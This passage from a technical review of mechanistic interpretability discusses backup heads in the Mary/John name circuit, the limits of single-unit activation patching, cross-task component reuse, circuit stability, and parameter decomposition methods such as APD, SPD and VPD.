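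The 118 other heads thus help the model by 1.44 when the circuit is present and hurt it by about 1.08 when the circuit is missing. Neither figure is a better measure of their real contribution. This is a problem for faithfulness scores, which measure the damage from removing everything outside a circuit.

The sign of a head's INT is not enough to identify its role, because INT combines the head's relations with the entire rest of the network. The name movers and most of the backups have negative values, and the heads that detect repetition have positive ones. But the negative name movers also have positive values, even though they relate to other heads quite differently from the heads that detect repetition. For example, removing S-inhibition head 8.6 reduces the benefit of the induction heads, because less of their signal gets through, but it also halves the harm done by both negative name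 movers.

### Backup heads that do not back up

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked whether each of the eight backups really stands in for the name movers, by comparing the effect of removing it before and after the name movers were gone:

| Backup head | Change in its effect when the name movers are removed |
|---|---|
| 11.2 | +0.596 |
| 10.2 | +0.260 |
| 10.6 | +0.097 |
| 11.9 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | +0.028 |
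| 10.1 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | +0.009 |
| 10.10 | −0.015 |

The last three barely respond, although they are among the four heads that behave most like name movers. They copy names, but on this evidence they do not take over when the name movers fail. Head 10.1 also showed no measurable response in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. Head 11.2 changes most, from hurting performance on the task to helping it.

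This seems to conflict with the co-ablation study, in which Gong and colleagues found that the known backups tended to become more important after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues normally set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced their activations with those from matched three-name sentences. This probably isn't the main reason the results differ, since the co-ablation ranking worked slightly better with averages or randomly drawn activations than with zeros.

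The measure probably matters more. Gong and colleagues measured shifts in the scores of all possible next words, and for each backup head, less than 1% of the squared size of that shift lay along the difference between "Mary" and "John". A head could therefore become much more important by this measure without having any more influence on the choice between the two names.

Where Gong and colleagues did measure the logit difference, they reported an average over the eight backup heads, which can rise even if several of them do nothing. In the table above, heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about four fifths of the total increase. Both studies found that the group compensates, but they don't show that all eight heads do.

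### What patching one unit at a time cannot detect

Researchers who know that a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference often want to reuse that number, for example to predict what happens when an earlier head changes too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) asked in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* whether patching one unit at a time could ever show that reusing the number this way is a mistake.

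Suppose that unit A feeds unit B, and that B always copies A. On the clean input both are 1. Consider two possible rules for the output:

Y = b

Y = b + 5(a − 1)(b − a)

If we patch A to 0, B recomputes and also becomes 0, and both rules give 0. If we patch B to 0, A stays at 1, and both rules still give 0. The rules agree whatever value we patch into either unit alone, because one of the two brackets is always zero. To tell them apart, we have to set both units. With A set to 0 and B held at 1, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives −4.

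Patching one unit at a time leaves quickly more undetermined as the number of units grows. Suppose the output is a polynomial in the activations of two units, A and B, with no term above the third degree. This polynomial has ten coefficients. Patching A alone varies the activations along one line, and patching B alone varies them along another. On each line, the polynomial has only four coefficients. The two lines share the clean point, so the experiments determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities and leave the other three, or 30%, undetermined. With five units, single patches determine 16 of 56 quantities and leave 71.4% undetermined.

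These percentages assume that each unit depends linearly on earlier ones. If the connection runs through a softmax, the function that sets attention weights, single patches can in principle detect every polynomial term. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 pairs of attention blocks in runs of GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, summarising each block by a single number. Single patches could always detect the hidden term that the connection predicted to some degree, but in 171 of the 185 cases its mean square was over ten times larger when both blocks were patched together. The team chose this analysis after looking at the data. It measures how visible such a term would be and doesn't show that any of the models contains one.

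### Does a name mover's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues also tested for an interaction directly in the Mary circuit. Let A be an S-inhibition head and B a name mover, and let A′ and B′ be replacement outputs taken from other prompts. The test compares the effect of replacing B's output after A has changed with the effect of replacing it in the intact model:

T = [Y(A′, B′) − Y(A′, B)] − [Y(A, B′) − Y(A, B)]

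If T is zero, the effect measured in the intact model carries over. Single patches leave out two of the four runs. In one, the team replaced the outputs of both A and B. In the other, they replaced A's output while holding B's at its original value.

They ran the test on the four S-inhibition heads paired with the three name movers, using three prompts and 256 combinations of replacement outputs per run. They kept 31 of the 36 runs, dropping those that failed or whose output barely varied. In the median run, the root-mean-square change in the name mover's effect across all combinations was 2.62% of the effect's typical size, or about 0.007 on the logit difference. The largest change in a run was typically 17.4%.

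A cubic polynomial fitted to the single patches would have been a poor substitute for the extra runs. It predicted T with a typical error of 7.45, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

The team then preregistered two limits on the average change and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight templates. One limit, 0.10 on the logit difference, was lenient, at about 14 times the change they had already seen. The other, 1% of the full range of the name mover's effects, was stricter. The average change stayed below both limits in all eight templates. The team had also planned a comparison with heads that have no known part in the task, but most of those interactions were too close to rounding error to measure. Because the plan required every criterion to be met, they still call the result exploratory.

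Interactions are possible almost everywhere in a transformer, but the one that Kadu and colleagues looked for on this link was usually tiny, which helps anyone who wants to reuse a measured effect. The value of −2.281 for head 9.9 is consistent with this result because it compares two states of the entire rest of the network, including the other name movers, while the carry-over test changes only one earlier head.

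The test also leaves out the main way the two heads are related. S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, and so what they write. Kadu and colleagues fixed what the name mover wrote, which blocks that route. In the example where B copies A, suppose the output equals B. The carry-over test gives T = 0, because B's value has the same effect whatever A is. Yet removing A alone, B alone, or both together lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1.

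The result also covers only 12 pairs of heads in one small model on one task. Within those limits, a researcher can measure how much a given output from head 9.9 changes the answer and reuse that measurement after changing head 8.6. But in a normal run, changing head 8.6 would also change where head 9.9 attends and therefore what it outputs, and the researcher can't predict the new output from the carry-over test.

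## Does a component's importance carry over to other inputs and tasks?

A unit's importance can also change when only the task changes. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed how misleading this can be, using a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 from the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip down to each of its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

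Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any of the three games, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. In some of these cases only Donkey Kong stopped, so a researcher might conclude that those transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this sort of finding "grossly misleading". A transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, which any program can use. Suppose a transistor is needed only for subtraction, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting up. Removing the transistor would stop Donkey Kong but not the other two, and it would also stop a fourth game that subtracts while starting up. The transistor helps start Donkey Kong, but its role is to help subtract, which we can describe without mentioning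 the game. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming, whom Cocks (2016) quotes in *On like Donkey Kong*, makes a similar point about radios. If removing a part makes a radio whistle, it doesn't follow that the part was there to prevent whistling.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski calls the study's comparison of a chip to a brain "provocative, but misleading". He says that brains have spare circuits, and that a chip can run any software while a brain's software is its hardware. The first point seems to support Jonas and Kording's argument, since spare circuits make it harder to interpret the effect of removing a part. The second is a better objection, and it applies to neural networks too. The 6502 came out six years before Donkey Kong, so nobody could have designed one of its transistors for the game. But a network's weights are its program,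 so training could produce a head that serves only one task.

Other replies attribute the problem to the experiment. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests setting the inputs of small groups of transistors and watching their outputs, which would reveal logic gates and then adders. This works if we know which transistors belong together, but nobody knows the equivalent for the brain.

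Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, attribute the problem to removing parts one at a time. They evolved a tiny network that scores 337 on average at Space Invaders, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing neuron 0 barely affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Shapley values, which average over many combined removals, ranked neuron 0 first. This may well be a better ranking, but it doesn't answer Jonas and Kording's objection, because a transistor's Shapley value for Donkey Kong wouldn't show that the transistor subtracts. Jonas and Kording suggested finding behaviours that isolate one function, for example by having the chip repeat the same arithmetic operation at every step.

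### Reuse, necessity and specificity

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested language models for the same problem in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- the Mary task
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
- an easy set of multiple-choice science questions
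- a harder set of the same kind

They ran everything twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with hidden-layer neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000).

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with an attribution method and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. *Reuse* is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts:

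reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

*Necessity* compares removing S with removing a random set of other units, matched in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

The *specificity gap* for a task is the drop in accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task from removing the other five tasks' circuits. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points.

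| Units and attribution method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and blocks recur across prompts, but removing one task's circuit harms another task about as much as its own. Removing a circuit made of neurons harms its own task far more than other tasks, but few of its neurons recur across prompts. These results come from zero ablation, and mean ablation gave the same pattern.

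The near-zero gap under EAP-IG is less surprising because the method strongly favours MLP blocks. A typical circuit included 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma-2 2B, and 30 to 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks will probably make it fail at any task, so the result is weak evidence about whether attention heads are task-specific. RelP selected a more varied mix of components in the Gemma models, where its gap was about 13 points, but it had almost no gap in the other three models.

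Li and Subramani also looked at the units that only one of two tasks used, counting only heads and blocks that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Removing these units generally hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its units were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%. So a unit that appears in only one task's circuit may not be specific to that task, much like the Donkey Kong transistor.

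Neuron reuse may be low partly because so many neurons are counted. The top 10% of Gemma-2 2B's neurons is about 24,000, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce subject–verb agreement in a Llama model. Many of the 24,000 probably have tiny effects whose order changes easily, and reuse counts every neuron equally. Li and Subramani removed the few neurons that do recur, and the extra loss, compared with removing a random set, was about half of the model's accuracy. Small effects can't fully explain the low reuse, though, because neurons recurred much less than heads and blocks at every circuit size from the top 1% to the top 30%.

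The Mary task suggests another reason. Removing its neuron circuit didn't change accuracy. Nor did removing the 256 learned features that recurred across sentences in Gemma-2 2B, which still got every sentence right. But removing each sentence's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. This makes sense, since "Mary" and "Alice" are different names, but the second removal took out over a thousand features per sentence rather than 256, which could also explain some of its larger effect.

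### Units that several tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani recorded where the three heads attended from the end of 16 prompts per task:

| Head | Attention to the marker that starts the text | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4.10 | 76% | 10% |
| 9.21 | 42% | 39% |
| 15.18 | 14% | 74% |

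Head 4.10 is an *attention sink*, a head that puts most of its attention on the start of the text regardless of content. Head 15.18 attends to what the task is about. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the words "true" and "false" in the logic task, and 47% on the names in the Mary task. Head 9.21 is between these two. On multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.

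Head 15.18 may therefore gather the relevant words for any task, though attention patterns alone can't show that later layers use them.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) went further by using interventions to compare the circuits for two tasks. The study first found the Mary circuit again in GPT-2 medium, a larger model than the one Wang and colleagues studied. It then traced the circuit for a task called Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. On both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late "mover" heads copy a word to the output. The circuits differ mainly in the heads between these two stages. On the Mary task, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name, while on Colored Objects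 a different set of heads points them towards the right colour.

GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their signal across all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked as it does on the Mary task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the Mary circuit.

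Li and Subramani object that studies like this can't tell whether two tasks share a method or just the units that every task needs. This is a fair criticism of the 78% overlap, but it applies less to the intervention, because knowing that tasks generally need the inhibition heads wouldn't let us predict how the mover heads respond to them. Merullo and colleagues also note that the published circuit for the greater-than task shares almost no heads with the Mary circuit in GPT-2 small.

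Two tasks can also share only their last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads chosen on symbolic problems still had an effect when the problems were in ordinary language. But both kinds of problem had yes-or-no answers, so the shared heads might process the evidence or only produce the answer.

### New wording, new samples and new seeds

Circuits can vary a great deal even within a single task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, much as a poll is an estimate from a sample of voters.

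The first experiment used exact patching in GPT-2 small to measure the effect of each connection for each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, so a connection with an average effect of 0.10 would typically vary by about 0.05. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They next ran the whole search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the Mary, agreement and greater-than tasks. They varied the prompts in three ways and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped, using the Jaccard index. They also counted how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

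| What changed | Average overlap | Answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should count as stable only if its overlap averages above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The average of 0.561 is well below that threshold.

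The order of these results is unexpected, since two fresh sets of prompts should differ at least as much as two resamples of the same set. Méloux and colleagues take this order as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the list of connections. It might also reflect some detail of the setup, such as the omission of the agreement task from the paraphrasing figure.

Some of these circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the Mary circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and instability is not very worrying in a circuit that doesn't reproduce the behaviour. These circuits also had only 3 to 12 connections, so changing a single connection can greatly change the overlap. Two circuits of seven connections that share six of them overlap by only 6/8, or 0.75, which would fail the proposed standard.

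Rewording a prompt can change a circuit without replacing it. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Nainani and colleagues found in 2024 that the Mary circuit carried over to variants of the prompt but gained some extra incoming connections.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) makes circuits in image classifiers almost independent of the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a search, by combining the results of 1,000 random deletions from the data. Across 40 seeds and 100 classes of image, the average overlap between circuits was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. This removes one source of noise but doesn't show that the circuit is right, because the average of 1,000 random draws will be close to the average of another 1,000 even if the method makes the same mistake every time.

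### Different jobs, one general job or a noisy estimate

A unit can appear to matter on one set of prompts but not on another for at least three reasons. It may do different jobs on the two sets. It may do one general job that only one set requires. Or it may be about equally important on both, and the estimate of its importance may be wrong.

Noise is the easiest to test for. Exact patching on a given pair of prompts gives the same result every time, so if a unit's exact effect differs between prompts, the difference is real, though it may come from the rest of the network rather than the unit. Researchers can therefore replace the attribution scores with exact measurements and see how much of the variation disappears. Méloux and colleagues did this for single connections, and a good deal of variation remained.

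An average over prompts also has sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, the standard error with n prompts is 0.5/√n of the mean, or 5% with 100 prompts. A strong connection should then be in the circuit for every sample, while connections near the cut-off will be in it for some samples and not others. If two samples give different circuits, researchers should therefore check whether they differ only in connections near the cut-off.

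Removing a component can't tell us whether it does one general job, however many prompts we use. We would expect a specificity gap near zero from a head that copies words for every task, but also from a block that does six unrelated jobs or one that only keeps the residual stream usable. A large gap is just as ambiguous, because the component may do a general job that the other five tasks don't need. Huang's copying heads didn't pass a specificity test against addition, but they could still have a definite role in copying.

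When two tasks depend on the same large unit, such as an MLP block, one can check whether they also depend on the same neurons inside it. If they do, the block may be doing one job for both tasks. If they depend on different neurons, it is probably doing two. Li and Subramani's data suggest different jobs. Gemma-2 2B's neuron circuit for addition had 851 neurons, and on average only 25 of them were also in another task's circuit, although the tasks used nearly all the same blocks. Still, a general job could be spread over so many neurons that none of them scores highly enough to be included in a circuit.

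The best way to test whether a head's role carries over is to propose the role on one task and use it to predict the result of an intervention on another, as Merullo and colleagues did. If the inhibition heads had done something unrelated on Colored Objects, making them behave as they do on the Mary task would probably not have shifted the movers' attention as predicted. The tasks should also differ in as few operations as possible, as Jonas and Kording recommended, so that a failed prediction can be attributed to the proposed role rather than to other differences between the tasks.

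The result can depend on how the researcher words the component's role. Induction heads usually help to predict a repeated sequence, but on the Mary task they signal where a name first occurred. If their role is worded as "find the earlier occurrence of this word and pass on information from just after it", they may be doing the same thing in both tasks, with later heads using the result differently. A researcher who chooses the wording after seeing both tasks can nearly always find one broad enough to cover them, so the prediction is a real test only if she fixes the wording first.

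## Are the components found in the network, or do they come from how it was divided?

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks mostly recur from prompt to prompt, while circuits made of neurons mostly don't. The models and tasks are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the choice of unit.

A layer with two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, p and q, and stores them as

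n₁ = p + q and n₂ = p − q

The next layer adds the two neurons, so the output is 2p and q makes no difference to it. We can now remove either a neuron or a quantity by setting it to zero:

| Input | Output | Effect of removing n₁ | Effect of removing n₂ | Effect of removing p | Effect of removing q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, q = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| p = 1, q = −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

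Removing the neurons shows that each of the two is essential on one input and idle on the other, while removing the quantities p and q shows that one matters on both inputs and the other on neither. All of these measurements are correct. Dividing the layer into p and q seems better because one short rule then covers both inputs, but in a real network nobody knows p and q in advance.

### Learned features

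The most popular way to look for such quantities is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Transcoders* are similar, but they approximate what an MLP block computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

A larger dictionary tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which is known as *feature splitting*. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small language model. Nearly all the features were in use at both sizes, whereas the number in use should have levelled off if the model had a fixed stock of features. A geometric check also indicated that the larger dictionaries were splitting features rather than finding new ones.

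The usual tests of quality don't show which dictionary is right, or whether a high-scoring dictionary's directions belong to the network. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### Dividing the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing the weights instead of the activations, since training stores whatever the network has learned in its weights. They put all the weights into one long vector θ and look for vectors that add up to it:

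θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each piece has as many entries as θ, so it can spread over many neurons and several layers. Braun and colleagues call the pieces "parameter components", although at this stage they are only units.

A vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so requiring the pieces to add up to θ doesn't determine what they are. Braun and colleagues also want the network to need as few pieces as possible on any one input, and they want each piece to be simple. They base these criteria on the minimum description length principle, which says that the best description of data is the shortest. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but is longer than necessary and doesn't "carve the network at its joints".

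Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), learns the pieces by repeating three steps:

1. Run the network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each piece matters to the output.
2. Add up only the k pieces with the highest scores and run the network with that sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the pieces to bring this output closer to the original, while keeping the sum of all the pieces close to θ and penalising complicated pieces.

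A piece counts as complicated if its matrices have high rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it reads from, so a rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has a column for each input, and only the columns for active inputs affect the output, so the natural pieces are the five columns. Standard matrix factorisations could find at most two pieces, because the matrix has rank two. APD found all five, in almost exactly the right directions (cosine similarity 0.998) but about 11% too short. Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a piece for each function, though some pieces also included part of a second function.

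APD is impractical for large models. Every piece takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to guess k, and the results are very sensitive to it. Errors in the gradient scores also do lasting damage, because the scores determine which pieces the method trains.

### Learning what can be removed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both the large pieces and the gradient scores. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces:

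W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

A matrix can be divided into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition. Pieces that always act together can be grouped afterwards.

For each piece, a small helper network predicts a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1, based on how strongly the current input activates the piece. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random number m between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, a piece with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and a piece with g = 0 can lose any amount, including all of it. Training penalises any change in the network's output, and it also penalises every g above zero. The importance of a piece should therefore stay high only on inputs where weakening the piece would change the network's output.

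SPD recovered the columns of the first toy network almost perfectly, with lengths within about 3% of the right ones. The team then inserted an identity matrix, which copies two numbers without changing them, and SPD split it into two pieces. But an identity matrix can be split along any two perpendicular axes:

I = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ

The network needs both pieces on almost every input, so the training objective determines only their sum and does not favour e₁ and e₂ over f₁ and f₂. For a larger matrix of this kind, the team accepted individual pieces that looked arbitrary because they always act together and so belong to one group.

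The two methods also disagree about that larger matrix. In the network that computes 100 functions, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, roughly one per function. SPD split it into 50 pieces that form a single group. The team had been unsure which answer was right, and decided in favour of SPD because its pieces matched the original computation more closely and because k had probably been set badly for APD. These reasons are sensible, but the network's mechanisms were supposed to be known already, and the accepted answer still changed with the method. SPD also produced about one piece per function when the penalty on importance was too high, though it then reproduced the output poorly. In the toy networks with several layers, its results varied with the random seed.

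*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends SPD to small transformers. It also describes a rival method that looks for sparsely used directions by reconstructing gradients instead of weights, and allows higher-rank pieces.

### Why an adversary chooses what to remove

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the latest method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), in a 2026 paper. VPD keeps the rank-one pieces and the learned importance values but adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unimportant pieces.

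Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition that shows why this helps. For every prompt x, it has an invented piece θₓ that makes the network give the right output on x, and it marks that piece as the only important one for that prompt. One more piece makes all the pieces sum to θ. If we switch off everything except the important piece, the output is right on every prompt. But this decomposition is only a lookup table, and we could build it without looking inside the network.

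The fake fails if some of the other pieces can also be left on, because they interfere with θₓ. VPD therefore requires the output to stay the same whatever combination of unimportant pieces is removed, in whole or in part. This also handles pieces that cancel each other. If one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

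SPD's random removals approximate this requirement, but they mostly measure average damage, and the worst combinations can be too rare to turn up. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random removal alone, an adversary could make the model's output a worse match to the original than a random output. VPD's adversary uses gradient ascent to adjust each m between g and 1, pushing the output as far as possible from the original. The pieces and importance values are trained to withstand this. An importance value can guarantee that a piece stays on but never that it is off, which makes it harder to get the right output by cleverly selecting pieces.

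VPD also has a new penalty for pieces that combine unrelated jobs. Suppose one piece is needed at 100 positions in a text, 50 for each of two jobs. The ordinary penalty is 100 whether or not the piece is split in two. The new penalty for a piece needed n times is n · log₂(1 + n), which comes to 666 for the single piece and 567 for the pair, so training favors the split.

### What a small language model divides into

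Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards but far larger than the earlier toy networks. They allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 weight matrices, and the method used about 10,000. An average of 205 of these, about 2%, were important at any one position in a text.

The pieces reproduced the model reasonably well, depending on what else was left on. The table gives the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss), along with the share of the original training at which the model itself had reached the same error:

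| Pieces left on | Error | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Late training improves accuracy only slightly, so a small loss in accuracy is equivalent to losing a large share of the training. This makes the last row look worse than it is.

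The results under adversarial search are more worrying. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320, by which point the output bore almost no relation to the original. Some combinations of "unimportant" pieces therefore have a large effect on the output when removed together.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too much to ask. A network in superposition always has a little noise from mechanisms it isn't using, and an adversary could remove only the noise that pushes one way. This is a good point, but they had already limited the problem by making the adversary use the same removals on all 128 texts in a batch. With tens of thousands of values to adjust, the adversary may still have fitted the noise in that batch. The researchers expect a better version of the method could be much more robust.

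The helper network that produces the importance values is also much bigger than the language model being explained. Judging by its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many. Scaling the method will therefore take a lot of compute, though this isn't an objection to the pieces themselves.

The number of pieces in use barely depends on how many VPD is allowed, which is some evidence that the pieces are found in the network. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the allowance from half the usual number to four times as many, and the count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (using a slightly different definition of "in use"). With transcoders, the number of features in use kept growing with the size of the dictionary. The pieces were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, judging by how often a language model could spot the odd one out in a set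 of texts.

VPD's division also cuts across attention heads. Head 1 in the model's second layer mostly attends to the previous word, so a researcher who studies heads would call it a previous token head. In VPD's division, this behaviour comes from a pair of pieces, one in the weights that compute queries and one in the weights that compute keys, and both have substantial weight in several heads. Subtracting the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them strongly. Whether the model has one head with this job or one mechanism spread across a layer therefore depends on the choice of unit.

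As a practical test, the team edited a single piece to make the model complete every emoticon with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method using 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The team admit they picked an easy case.

### Importance that depends on the input by design

Parameter decomposition defines components by how their importance changes with the input. Most importance scores change this way, but researchers usually treat it as a nuisance. A good component is necessary on some inputs but not on others, and the division is trained so that the network needs as few components as possible on each input.

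The division therefore depends on the texts used to find it. If those texts always need two mechanisms together, the objective provides little incentive to separate them, even if other texts would need only one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using this dependence to decompose a model for a narrow set of texts, which could require less compute.

This definition can also mark a redundant unit as unimportant. In the earlier network, the output is max(A, B) + C, with A = 1, B = 0.9 and C = 0.3. If each unit depends on its own piece of the weights, the output stays at 1.3 as long as A and C are intact, whatever happens to B. The minimal solution therefore marks A and C as important and B as unimportant, which fits the view that an unused backup isn't a component on this input.

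If B also equals 1, however, the output is safe when either A or B is protected, but not when neither is. Protecting both carries a larger penalty than protecting one, so the objective favours marking only one as important, without determining which. It would treat two identical kidneys the same way, although both are working. For inputs like this, learned importance can't be the only test of whether something is a component.

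High importance also doesn't show what a piece does. When the team traced how the model closes an angle bracket, removing one piece in the last attention layer ruined the prediction. They think this piece probably just keeps activations at their usual size, which would make it a standing condition, like the bracket on the bicycle.

The same example shows how much the removal test affects the size of a mechanism. When the team switched off everything outside the circuit, 14 pieces were enough to predict the closing bracket. But those 14 failed completely once an adversary could turn other pieces back on. For almost the same prompt, a search that allowed for the adversary kept 162 pieces.

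### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked whether only one explanation passes once a researcher has settled on the behaviour, the units and the test. It used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as combining "A or B" with "not both", or checking whether "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. The question is which method the network uses, and where.

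They searched in two ways. The first search started with circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and listed every way of reading each one's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. The second search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interventions. When they changed a step in the algorithm and made the corresponding change in the neurons, the outputs had to agree every time.

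| Starting point | What passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all |
| Algorithms | 159 matches, including some for each of the two algorithms |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting with algorithms. No network had just one circuit with just one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

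Many of the readings could come from how we choose which activations count as "on". Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1, and a neuron's activation is A + B, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2. Either label might be consistent with the rest of some circuit, but the neuron is an adder, and the method only allowed for logic gates.

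The circuit count is also weaker evidence about the intact network than it seems. A circuit passed if it could compute XOR with everything else switched off, which is the weak kind of test that the lookup table passes. Some of the 85 circuits may be able to compute XOR without being what normally computes it. Others may be real duplicates, so finding several would not be a mistake. A stricter test would probably reject many of the circuits, but the 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed tests that used interventions. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

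### Can every network be divided?

All these methods assume that a network has separable parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The methods couldn't take apart a network that used all its mechanisms equally on every input.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, turned the assumption into a test for classifiers. They cut out a smaller subnetwork for each class and combine their scores. The network passes if three things hold:

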